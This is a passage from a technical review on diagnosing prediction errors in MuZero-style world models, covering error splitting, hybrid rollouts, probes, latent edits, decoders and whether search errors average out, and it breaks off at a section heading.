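Suppose the agent has an alternative with a true return of 5.6, which its model predicts exactly. The original path has a true return of 6.0 and a predicted return of 5.7, so an agent that picks the higher prediction chooses correctly. Repairing the dynamics function lowers the original path's prediction to 5.5, and the agent switches to the worse option.

In general, let option 1 be better than option 2, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors in their predicted returns. The model ranks them in the wrong order only if

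$$e_2 - e_1 > J_1 - J_2$$

Underestimating both options by 3 does not change the agent's choice. An error of 0.05 can reverse the choice if the options are nearly equal, but then the agent loses very little. An engineer tracing a bad action should therefore split the error into parts for both the chosen action and the better one, then check which part differs between the two actions by more than the gap in their true values.

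MuZero's search averages the returns of many paths, so the two parts have to be averaged over the same paths. The policy prior needs a separate check, because an error in it can make the agent choose badly even if every return it predicted was right. For example, if the policy head gives a good action a probability of 0.5 at the re-encoded state but 0.01 at the unrolled one, the search may never try that action.

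### Finding the depth at which the error arises

The dynamics part can be divided further by mixing real and imagined steps. In a hybrid rollout, the agent takes the first $l$ actions in the real environment, encodes the resulting observation, and unrolls the model for the remaining $k - l$ actions. The predicted return is

$$P_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \gamma^i u_{t+i}^0 + \sum_{i=l}^{k-1} \gamma^i u_{t+l}^{i-l} + \gamma^k v_{t+l}^{k-l}$$

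The rewards for the real steps are still the agent's own predictions, made from re-encoded states. This keeps errors in the reward output from mixing with errors in the dynamics. With $l = 0$ the formula gives $\hat{J}$, and with $l = k$ it gives $\tilde{J}$, so the changes along the way add up to the dynamics part:

$$\hat{J} - \tilde{J} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} (P_l - P_{l+1})$$

Each difference is the change in the prediction when a real step and a fresh encoding replace one application of the dynamics function. For the two-action example, we also assume that the final value predicted after one real step and one imagined step is 5.0.

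| Real steps before unrolling | Second reward | Value at the end | Total | Difference from the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 | |

The first application of the dynamics function lowers the prediction by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.4, which add up to the dynamics part of +0.2. For a path of five actions, the calculation takes six encodings and 15 applications of the dynamics function.

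Hybrid rollouts are also a construction. The blindfold test by de Vries and colleagues closely resembles them because it alternates between encoding and unrolling, but it measures how well the agent plays and doesn't divide an error into parts.

A single large difference suggests that the model handles one particular transition badly, while many similar ones suggest a steady drift. This reading can be wrong when a prediction changes abruptly. Suppose that in the corridor the encoder outputs the true distance, but the dynamics function subtracts 0.8 per step instead of 1, and the model predicts the reward as soon as the latent state is 1 or less. If the rollout starts six steps away, six imagined steps bring the latent state to 1.2, so the model misses the reward. After one real step, the encoder outputs 5, and five imagined steps bring this to 1, so the model predicts the reward on time.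 Comparing the hybrid rollouts therefore attributes the entire error to the first step, although the dynamics function makes the same mistake at all six.

### Where the re-encoded state misleads

The split treats the heads' predictions at re-encoded states as the baseline. But the value head is trained on only one freshly encoded state for every five unrolled ones. If encoded and unrolled states lie in different regions of latent space, as they did in MountainCar, the head's predictions may be accurate for unrolled states but wrong for encoded ones.

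The two-action example may be such a case. The search predicted 5.1, close to the final value of 5. The split still assigns an error of −0.4 to the heads and encoder and +0.5 to the dynamics function, because the head gives 4.6 at a re-encoded state that the search never evaluated. The −0.4 error had no effect on this search, but it could matter later, when the agent reaches the state and encodes it as the root of a new search.

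The unrolled latent state may also contain information that the re-encoded one lacks. The Atari agents that Hamrick and colleagues trained received only the four previous frames, which don't show when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will stop being edible. A latent state encoded just after Pacman has eaten a power pill could, in principle, keep track of the remaining time as the model unrolls, but an encoding of four later frames could not include it. The unrolled prediction would then be the better one, and the split would wrongly count the difference as a dynamics error.

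A fault in the encoder can also look like a fault in the dynamics function. Suppose an agent starts a game of Breakout with a single frame, which doesn't show the ball's direction. The model unrolls from this first encoding and predicts the wrong rewards. The later encodings draw on several frames, so the predictions from re-encoded states are right. The split attributes the whole error to the dynamics function, although its input lacked the necessary information. Hybrid rollouts would show a large difference at the first step and small ones afterwards, but a dynamics function that handles only the first transition badly would produce the same pattern.

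An error caused by the training objective can be attributed either to the dynamics or to the heads and encoder. In the claim-or-fold example, the unrolled model predicts a reward of 10 for claiming after the gamble, but the true average for an agent that always claims is 4, so the error is 6. If the reward output correctly predicts −10 for claiming in L, the predictions from re-encoded states also average 4, and the error is attributed to the dynamics. But the agent has never claimed in L, so the reward output may predict 10 there as well. The predictions from re-encoded states then average 10, and the same error is attributed to the heads and encoder.

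### Repairing parts that were trained together

The corridor agent whose dynamics function subtracts 0.8 per step also has a reward output that predicts a reward at a latent state of 1 or less, when the obvious threshold would be 0. With these two settings, the agent predicts the reward at the right step from every distance up to five. MuZero's training also unrolls five steps, so training on these paths would produce no error to correct.

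An engineer might compare the unrolled and re-encoded states, see that the dynamics function falls short by 0.2 per step, and change it to subtract exactly 1. The states then match. But from four steps away, the latent state now reaches 1 after three steps, and the model predicts the reward too early. It makes this mistake from every distance greater than one, so the change has broken predictions that were correct before.

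Researchers have described the same problem in systems made of separate models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) notes that improving the output of one component in an image captioning system doesn't guarantee better captions. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show that improving one model can make a system worse even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it. In one of their examples, two models feed a third and their errors offset each other, so correcting one error leaves the other with nothing to offset it. They also found the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

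Wu and colleagues studied models that engineers train separately. MuZero trains all its parts on one loss, which directly pushes each part to adjust to the others' mistakes, so compensation seems at least as likely there. Retraining the heads after repairing the dynamics function would correct the threshold in the corridor, but it would also make it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the repair. The contrastive penalty avoids the sudden mismatch because the heads can adapt while the two paths move together.

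Even when the dynamics part of the error is zero, the other part still combines errors from the encoder and the value head. In the two-action example, the value head gives 4.6 at the re-encoded final state, whose true value is 5. The encoder may give the same latent state to this position and to another, equally common one worth 4.2. The best single prediction for both is then 4.6, and no value head trained on squared errors could do better. Alternatively, the encoder may give the two positions different latent states, and the value head may have failed to learn the difference. The error is −0.4 in both cases, and telling them apart requires finding out what information the latent state contains.

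## What does it prove when a probe can or cannot read the environment state?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the environment, such as the position of the ball in Breakout, from an agent's latent states. If the probe succeeds, the latent states contain information about that property. This helps with the case at the end of the last section, where the value head predicted 4.6 for a position worth 5 and either the encoder or the head could have been at fault. But the agent may not use the information that a probe can read, and a probe can fail even when nothing is wrong with the agent.

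### How to fit a probe

The engineer freezes the agent's weights, so that probing can't change the agent, and then takes five steps:

1. Choose a property. The engineer needs its true value for every example, which usually comes from a simulator. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, points out that this limits probing to properties someone has thought of in advance.
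2. Record the latent state and the true value of the property at each step of many episodes.
3. Set aside whole episodes for testing. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a random split by frame would put near copies of the training examples in the test set.
4. Fit the probe to the remaining episodes. A linear probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot z + b$, a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network.
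5. Score the predictions on the test episodes.

For properties that are numbers, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average $\bar{y}$ scores 0. Worse guesses give negative scores.

Fitting a probe changes only $w$ and $b$. When a decoder is trained jointly with the agent, like the one Guei and colleagues added to MuZero, its loss also updates the encoder and the dynamics function. The latent states may then contain a property only because training the decoder put it there.

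### Baselines and random labels

A probe score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Belinkov describes studies in which probes decoded a lot of information from networks with random weights. An untrained MuZero encoder would also pass much of the screen through to the latent state, so if a probe scored 0.75 on its latent states, training would have added little. A large network trained to predict the property directly from the observations gives an upper limit for the score.

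A large probe may also memorise its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo. In one task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. In the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label.

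| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network does almost as well on meaningless labels. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to stop networks from memorising, does not reliably help.

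However, accuracy on the control's random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The control also requires inputs that recur, as words do. An engineer could give each square in a grid world a random label, but a simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state.

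### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a game has a locked door with a reward of 5 behind it and a key that opens it. The background colour changes between episodes but doesn't affect play. An agent's latent state contains one number for the colour and another, $m$, that is 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Its value head computes $5m$. A probe reads both perfectly, but only the key affects the agent's decisions.

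Belinkov reviews experiments that found the same pattern in language models. In one, probes could predict a property that was useless for the model's task. In another, removing properties that probes had read easily did not always hurt the model's performance much.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed probing of a game-playing agent in this family. AlphaZero has no dynamics function, but each block of layers in its network outputs a grid the same size as MuZero's latent state for chess. The researchers took concepts such as king safety and mobility from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, including forks and pins. For most concepts, they fitted a linear probe to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 blocks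 and for many stages of training.

As controls, they fitted probes to the network's raw input and to random targets. Many concepts were easier to predict from the internal layers than from the input. The layers compute everything from the input, so they can't add information about a position, but they can put it in a form that a linear probe can read. Many concepts also appeared at about the same point early in training, and a second training run gave very similar results.

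This is good evidence that AlphaZero's network computes something close to human chess concepts, but McGrath and colleagues say that it shows correlation, not causation. They also predicted the value head's output from the concepts, and found that material mattered first, while king safety and mobility mattered only later in training. This result is also correlational, because when two concepts usually occur together, either can predict the output in place of the other.

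*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) avoided choosing concepts in advance. The researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's representations, kept those they could teach to another AI agent, and had four top grandmasters study example positions.

### Editing the latent state

To find out whether the agent uses a property, an engineer can change it in the latent state and watch the predictions. With a linear probe, the smallest change that raises the probe's reading by $\delta$ is

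$$z' = z + \frac{\delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the key example, changing the key's number from 0 to 1 raises the predicted value from 0 to 5, while changing the colour's number has no effect. An equally large change in a random direction serves as a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction may disrupt the predictions.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban without a separate world model. The agent is a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step. Linear probes read concepts from this state that predict the long-term effects of the agent's actions, and together these concepts form a plan. The researchers could steer the agent's behaviour by editing the plan inside the network. This is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan than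 a probe score alone, because editing a plan that played no part in choosing actions would not change behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later studied how the weights of such a network build its plans.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and scores, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions produced correlated changes in the models' predictions. Both models generate images of the game, so they need the ball's position even when it doesn't affect the value. A MuZero model doesn't generate images, so it might not keep the ball's position in those cases.

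An edit can also change more than the engineer intended. Suppose the recorded agent nearly always holds the key when it is in the second room. A probe for the key may then partly read the room, so editing the latent state along the probe's direction also changes the room information that the value head uses. The predicted value then changes even if the value head doesn't use information about the key.

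If a simulator is available, the engineer can avoid this by adding only the key to the game and encoding the new screen. If the true value rises by 5 and the predicted value doesn't change, the agent isn't using the key. This test doesn't need a probe, but a probe can then help show whether the encoder dropped the key or the head didn't use it.

### What a failed probe can mean

The simplest explanation for a failed probe is that the information is missing. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained agents on Cart Pole with a single video frame as input, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Probes for velocity had errors about 30% larger than those of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels.

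Another explanation is that the latent state contains the information in a form that the probe can't read. Suppose two latent numbers are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the agent holds the key exactly when the numbers are equal. Neither number is correlated with holding the key, so the best linear probe always guesses 0.5 and scores 0. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers and score 1. A value head with hidden layers can also multiply them.

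Relabelling the latent states invertibly preserves their information but can move a linear probe's score anywhere between perfect and useless. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by passing the true state of Cart Pole through a fixed, invertible network. A linear probe did poorly on the output, while a nonlinear probe still scored 1. If a linear probe fails, the next test should therefore be a nonlinear probe with a control for memorisation.

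The third explanation is that values don't depend on the property, in which case nothing is wrong. If a probe can't read the background colour, the encoder has dropped something useless. The key is a harder case, because it matters only while the door is locked. Say that the door is locked in 20% of the recorded states, and that the agent holds the key half the time whether or not the door is locked. Compare two encoders:

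| Encoder | Accuracy, door locked | Accuracy, door open | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key only while the door is locked | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Keeps the key only after the door is open | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The first encoder is fine and the second is broken, but the overall accuracies suggest the opposite. An engineer should therefore test the probe on the states where the property affects the value. The engineer can find these states by changing the property in the simulator and measuring how much the true value changes.

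The answer also depends on the policy. If the agent never walks to the door, the value of its state is the same with and without the key, so training on MuZero's loss does little to make the encoder represent the key. The agent then can't plan to use the door, even though the encoder fits its training targets. As in the junction example, the fault is in the objective or its data.

### Following a property through the unrolled states

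A probe of encoded states can't detect a bad dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner that used the true Cart Pole simulator as its model. They gave the planner the true state and added noise to the simulated transitions. The agent's reward fell as the noise grew, but the probes kept a perfect score because the noise didn't affect the states they were reading.

To check the dynamics function, an engineer can fit a probe on encoded states, apply it to unrolled ones, and compare its output with the real state after the same actions. The depth at which accuracy drops suggests where the model loses the property. However, de Vries and colleagues found that encoded and unrolled states can lie in different regions of the latent space, and a probe fitted in one region may fail in the other. In the corridor, a probe fitted to read distance directly from the encoder's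 output would output 70 for an unrolled state in which the other code represents a distance of 3 as 70, although the information is still there.

Fitting a second probe at each depth helps to tell a lost property from a change of code. Suppose an engineer gets these accuracies for the key, where guessing gives 50%:

| Dynamics steps | Probe fitted on encoded states | Probe fitted at this depth |
|---|---|---|
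| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 55% | 96% |
| 3 | 52% | 54% |

At the second step the code changes, but the key is still readable. At the third step neither probe can read the key. If the agent opens the door on that step, even this loss may be harmless.

The new probe can make the dynamics function look better than it is. Suppose the dynamics function only stores the starting state and the list of actions. A strong enough probe could learn the rules of the game and compute the result itself. It would then read the property from the unrolled state even though the dynamics function had predicted nothing. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so it is the better choice here if it already works on encoded states.

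In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) applies a probe to the model's imagined outcomes (its unrolled states) only after the probe passes two tests on encodings of real states. The probe must first read the property from states it wasn't fitted on. It must then use encodings of the real outcomes to detect the real effect of a change in the agent's actions.

Vakalis applied these tests to three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own encodings of video without rewards or a decoder. The probes measured the speed of a simulated running robot. Their $R^2$ was about 0.6 for current speed, 0.13 to 0.20 for real effects, and −6.3 to −3.4 for the effects the model predicted five steps ahead. In the last case, predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

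Yet the overall change in the imagined latent state pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change. The small part that the probe read as speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and about twice as large. Comparing whole latent states would not have revealed the error. Five models of another type did not fail this badly, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel runs did, though all of them were less accurate than encodings of the real outcomes.

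Even a probe that passes both of Vakalis's tests may misread unrolled states, because both tests use encodings of real observations. This is less of a concern for LeWorldModel, whose training pushes predicted states towards encoded ones. MuZero's training doesn't, so a probe could misread its unrolled states because they represent information differently from encoded states.

### Fitting a fresh head

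A probe can also predict the value itself. The engineer freezes the latent states, fits a new value head to true values from a simulator, and compares it with the agent's own head. This leads to a split of the value error. Let $E$ be the mean squared error of the agent's head, $E_z$ the lowest error that any function of the latent state could reach, and $E_o$ the lowest error that any function of the observations could reach. Then

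$$E = \underbrace{(E - E_z)}_{\text{head}} + \underbrace{(E_z - E_o)}_{\text{encoder}} + \underbrace{E_o}_{\text{observations}}$$

No part can be negative, because the encoder computes the latent state from the observations. Neither this nor the split in the previous section is an established test for MuZero.

Suppose the head predicts 4.6 for both of the two equally common positions worth 5 and 4.2, so $E = 0.4^2 = 0.16$. The two positions have different observations, so $E_o = 0$. If the encoder gives both positions the same latent state, $E_z = 0.16$ and the whole error comes from the encoder. If it gives them different latent states, a fresh head can learn to predict 5 and 4.2, so $E_z = 0$ and the error comes from the old head.

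The engineer can only estimate $E_z$ from the best head found so far. If the fresh head's error stops at 0.05 when 0 was possible, the split wrongly attributes 0.05 of error to the encoder. Trying larger heads and more data reduces this risk.

The choice of training data for the fresh head matters as well:

- With MuZero's own value targets, the fresh head would learn any error in those targets, and a fault in the objective would go unnoticed.
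- MuZero's value head has to serve both encoded and unrolled states. A fresh head fitted only to encoded states has an easier job and may do better even if the old head was as good as it could be. Fitting it to the same mixture makes the comparison fair.

The engineer can also train a new head on unrolled states only. If it predicts values well where the old head fails, the dynamics function has kept the necessary information. This would resolve one of the ambiguities left by the simulator experiments, where the heads might have failed even though the unrolled states were good. The warning about strong probes applies here too, since a powerful head could compute some of what the dynamics function should have computed.

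Fresh heads can detect lost information, but they can't show whether an error comes from the encoder or from the original head that reads the latent state. The corridor agent, for example, predicts its reward one step late either because the encoder always adds one to the distance or because the reward output predicts the reward only when the latent state reaches −1. Adding one is invertible, so the encoder loses no information, and a fresh reward output corrects the prediction in both cases. The split therefore attributes the error to the reward output both times. If the value head is also one step late, the split attributes the errors to both heads, although a single change to the encoder would fix them.

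*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) comes close to refitting heads by fitting linear probes on frozen latent states to predict stand-ins for reward and value, along with the environment state and the agent's actions. The task was to push a block to a target position. Across four working versions of a model, the state probe scored 0.89 or 0.90, while the success rate ranged from 49% to 93%. The amount of readable state information the encoders kept was almost the same, so it can't explain the gap. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) similarly report that their model matched or beat a rival on every probe but planned worse. They suggest that the dynamics model or the planner was responsible.

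### Probes of models without decoders

Few published studies have fitted probes to an unmodified MuZero, so the nearest evidence comes from related agents.

*SkyNet* (2026) probes a planning agent for a card game with face-down cards, using latent states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. For the number of face-down cards, linear probes scored 0.75 on the baseline agent and 0.85 on a version with extra prediction tasks and information about which player it was. With the extra tasks, probes also found modest traces of hidden information that they couldn't find in the baseline. Their absence from the baseline results doesn't by itself show a fault in that agent, because linear probes can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, and the hidden information may not have affected the agent's value estimates.

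TD-MPC2 is the best-studied case. It has no decoder and learns from rewards and values, but unlike MuZero it also learns to match its predicted latent states to encoded ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared it with two other world models on three simple control tasks. Nonlinear probes usually read positions with 0 to 7% of the error of the shuffled control. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% of the control's, and were clearly higher for agents that learned from video than for those that received the true state.

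To see whether poor velocity information was behind the poor predictions, they trained new video agents on Cart Pole with the true velocities as an extra input. These agents received the velocities only when encoding observations, and the dynamics function had to predict them from then on. The results for TD-MPC2 include an $R^2$ for how well unrolled states matched re-encoded ones after 10 steps:

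| Input | Velocity error, relative to control | Match after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.2% | 0.97 |
| Three video frames | 11.5% | 0.30 |
| Three frames and true velocities | 1.9% | 0.81 |
| One frame | 130.6% | 0.28 |

This is close to an oracle substitution for one piece of information. Much of the mismatch that looked like a dynamics error went away once the encoder received the right velocities. However, the researchers retrained the whole agent each time, so more than the velocity input changed. TD-MPC2's reward also changed little, even though its model improved.

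Vakalis found a closer link with performance in five released sizes of TD-MPC2 on the running task, using linear probes to measure transition error, the difference between the model's predictions and the real outcomes. Agents with larger measured transition errors tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Errors in predicted reward were small for all five agents and couldn't be used to identify the low scorers. The largest agent predicted rewards almost as well as any, but had the largest measured transition error and a very low score. With five related agents and a single task, this can't show that transition errors caused the low scores.

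Vakalis applied the stricter tests to three separately trained TD-MPC2 agents but could not interpret any of the results for imagined outcomes. In states from a trained policy, the probes read the current speed but couldn't detect the real effects of changed actions. In states from random play, they couldn't reliably read even the current speed.

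## Does training the model to reconstruct observations make its errors traceable?

Probes and fresh heads leave the agent unchanged, but engineers can also train the agent with a decoder that reconstructs an observation from every latent state. This makes some errors much easier to locate, because observations have a ground truth and latent states don't. But the extra training also changes the encoder and the dynamics function, so an engineer who wants to explain the failures of an ordinary MuZero agent may end up studying the errors of a different one.

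### Two extra losses and where their gradients go

Let $d$ be the decoder. The reconstruction loss compares its output with the real observation after each dynamics step:

$$L_d = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\, d(z_t^k)\big)$$

A latent consistency loss compares each unrolled latent state with the re-encoded one, and needs no decoder:

$$L_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^c\big(z_{t+k}^0,\, z_t^k\big)$$

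Guei and colleagues multiply these by weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ and add them to MuZero's own loss.

Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. As with MuZero's own losses, the gradient of the reconstruction loss at step $k$ flows back through all $k$ applications of the dynamics function into the encoder, so training changes the dynamics function and the encoder, as well as the decoder, to improve the reconstruction.

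Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from much less play. They argue that rewards, values and policies give the dynamics function too little to learn from, whereas the next latent state supplies at least a few hundred numbers per step. Their consistency loss is

$$\ell^c = -\cos\Big(\text{sg}\big[P_1(z_{t+k}^0)\big],\; P_2\big(P_1(z_t^k)\big)\Big)$$

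Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks, and $\cos$ is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the loss from adjusting the later encoding that serves as the target, as in de Vries and colleagues' contrastive penalty. The gradient still reaches the dynamics function and the encoding at time $t$.

This loss can reach its minimum even if the two latent states differ, because the cosine doesn't depend on vector length and only one of the states passes through $P_2$. An engineer who trains with it still has to compare the heads' predictions at unrolled and re-encoded states.

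Neither loss singles out a true latent state, because the decoder, the heads and $P_1$ can all undo a renaming of the latent states. The decoder helps because it outputs an image, which can be right or wrong.

### What the decoded boards and frames showed

Guei and colleagues trained one model for each of five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

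| Setting | Board games | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics steps in training | 5 | 5 |
| Simulations per move in training | 16 | 18 |
| Decoder weight $\lambda_d$ | 1 | 25 |
| Consistency weight $\lambda_c$ | 0 | 1 |
| Decoder's output | All input planes | Current frame only |

They first decoded states that came straight from the encoder. For positions from late in training, the decoded stones were in the right places in the board games and the outlines in Atari mostly matched, though the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. For positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encounters, the decoder drew stones that weren't there and left out bricks and ghosts.

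They then unrolled the model for 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed clear for the first few steps but were blurry by step 20. The Atari frames deteriorated faster, especially the small moving objects. When they projected whole episodes onto a few dimensions, the decoded board games followed the real ones even when the model had unrolled from the first move. The Atari episodes stayed aligned only with five-step unrolling, the length used in training.

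Comparing reconstructions at different unroll depths can separate some encoder errors from dynamics errors. A stone that the decoder draws correctly at step 0 but misplaces at step 3 suggests an error in the dynamics function. The blurry extra stones in Gomoku already appeared in reconstructions from fresh encodings, so unrolling can't have caused them. Guei and colleagues attribute them to a less accurate encoder, possibly because the board is larger.

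The missing ball in Breakout is harder to trace. It is also missing at step 0, which rules out the dynamics function but not the encoder or the decoder. The decoder is the more likely cause, because the agent scored about 359 points, which is hard to do without knowing where the ball is. The ball covers only a handful of the frame's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the average error.

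Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, changed the reconstruction loss for this reason. Theirs adds the error of the single worst pixel value to the average:

$$\mathcal{L}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}(X_i - Y_i)^2 + \max_{i}\,(X_i - Y_i)^2$$

With this loss, a decoder can't do well by drawing the background and ignoring the ball.

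A blurry reconstruction can also be correct. Suppose a ghost at a junction turns left or right with equal chance. The picture with the lowest expected squared error has a faint ghost on each side, so a decoder that draws this is working correctly. Beyond five steps, the decoder receives latent states unlike those it was trained on, so a bad picture at step 20 is as ambiguous as a failed probe.

### Which errors have a true reference

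Guei and colleagues also measured five kinds of unrolling error over 500 games from early in training and 500 from late in training. Only two of the five compare a prediction with the environment.

| Unrolled prediction | Compared with | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real observation | Environment |
| Reward | Reward actually paid | Environment |
| Latent state | Encoding of the real observation | The agent itself |
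| Policy | Policy head at that encoding | The agent itself |
| Value | Value head at that encoding | The agent itself |

The value error in this table is the difference between the unrolled and re-encoded predictions, which corresponds to the error from the dynamics. It leaves out error from the heads and encoder, so it can be 0 even when both predicted values are wrong.

The errors generally grew as the model unrolled further, but less in board games than in Atari. They were larger for positions from early in training. In both board games, they were also larger on the second player's moves than on the first player's, a difference that a single average over the whole game would hide.

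In Pong, the reward and value errors spiked at regular intervals. Guei and colleagues attribute the spikes to misaligned timing, with the model predicting the point on the wrong frame. Ye and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty. Even when it is easy to foresee that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, the exact frame is hard to predict. EfficientZero therefore predicts the running total of rewards along a path. On a fixed set of Pong recordings, predicting the total gave a larger error on the training data than predicting each reward separately, but a much smaller one on held-out data after five steps.

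In Breakout and Ms. Pacman the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues suggest that the model may keep errors from growing indefinitely. An error can also level off because the prediction no longer carries any information about the position. If half the positions are worth 1 and half −1, and the unrolled prediction is always 0, the squared error stays at 1 however many steps the model unrolls.

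### Decoding the search tree

A decoder can also show the states that the search visits. Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a search tree from a Gomoku game. Legal positions were clear, but positions that no real game could reach, such as one where a player had put a stone on an occupied point, were blurred.

In one branch, Black completes five in a row and the search continues. White then completes five as well, which wouldn't count in a real game because Black has already won. The decoded board is blurry here, but the predicted value still favours Black. To check that this wasn't a fluke, the researchers unrolled the model for up to 100 steps past the end of 500 games and compared the predicted values with the real results. This test therefore has a true reference, unlike the value errors above. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps.

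This matters because a search often continues past the end of the game. The share of nodes beyond the end grew as the game neared its last moves and as the number of simulations increased.

It also shows that a poor reconstruction is weak evidence of a wrong value estimate. If the search places a stone on an occupied point, no real board matches the resulting state, so the decoder has no correct output to match, though the correct value is clear enough. An engineer who tried to fix every node with a blurred reconstruction would spend much of the effort on harmless positions.

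*NashDreamer* (2026), which describes an agent for games with hidden information, makes this kind of inspection more systematic. Its "latent error trees" follow the agents' policy from the start of the game, leave out actions with probability below 0.05, and show the decoded latent state beside the true game state at each node. The model has separate outputs for the reward, the legal actions, whether the game continues, and each player's information. A node is orange if the largest error in any of these outputs is at least 0.2 and red if it is at least 0.5, and a label shows which output had that error.

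The label identifies the symptom but not necessarily the cause. All the outputs are computed from the same latent state, so if the dynamics function loses information about a card, the label identifies whichever output is most affected. The tree does show the first node where an error appears, which narrows the search a lot.

### Do the errors average out?

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays so well, even if its unrolled states get worse with depth, because the search averages many predicted values and their errors partly cancel.

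They tested this by averaging the predicted values of $N$ successive unrolled states and comparing the result with the same average over re-encoded states. In the board games, $N = 15$ and $N = 30$ match the average depth of trees with 400 and over 10,000 simulations, respectively. In Go, averaging made the error much smaller than at $N = 1$, probably because some unrolled values were too high and others too low. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with the error settling at around 0.2. In Pong, changing $N$ made no real difference because the unrolled values were off in the same direction throughout.

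The theoretical argument builds on a proof about UCT, a standard rule for choosing which action to search next. With enough simulations, UCT picks the best action. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of action $i$, and let each simulation return $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$. After $n_i$ simulations the average is

$$\bar{X}_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

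The guarantee still holds if every $\Delta_i$ goes to zero, however large the individual errors are. The argument depends entirely on this condition, which Guei and colleagues assume on the basis of their measurements.

There are good reasons to doubt it. All the nodes below an action descend from the same unrolled latent state, so if the first dynamics step loses a stone, every later value is likely to suffer from it. Suppose each error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have a correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ errors then has a standard deviation of

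$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and 400 simulations, the standard deviation of the mean error is 0.02 if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.25, it is 0.20, and more simulations can't bring it below that. The search also runs more simulations on actions whose values it overestimates, so it doesn't sample errors evenly.

Another gap is that $\mu_i$ stands for the true value, while the measurements used the agent's own predictions at re-encoded states. Even if the errors cancelled perfectly, we could conclude only that the search does as well as one using fresh encodings, and any error the two searches share would remain.

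However, the condition is stricter than good play requires, because an equal error in every action's value doesn't change how the actions rank. This may be why the constant bias in Pong didn't affect play. If the errors reverse the ranking, more search makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong action.

The final experiment varied the number of simulations in actual play. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with larger searches, and Pong scores stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which shouldn't have happened if the errors averaged out. Cancellation is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the board games, where the models were better to begin with, but not for these two Atari games. Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated value errors caused the drop, but they didn't repeat the search with a simulator,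 which would have helped separate the model's errors from those of the heads.

### Similar scores don't mean the same errors

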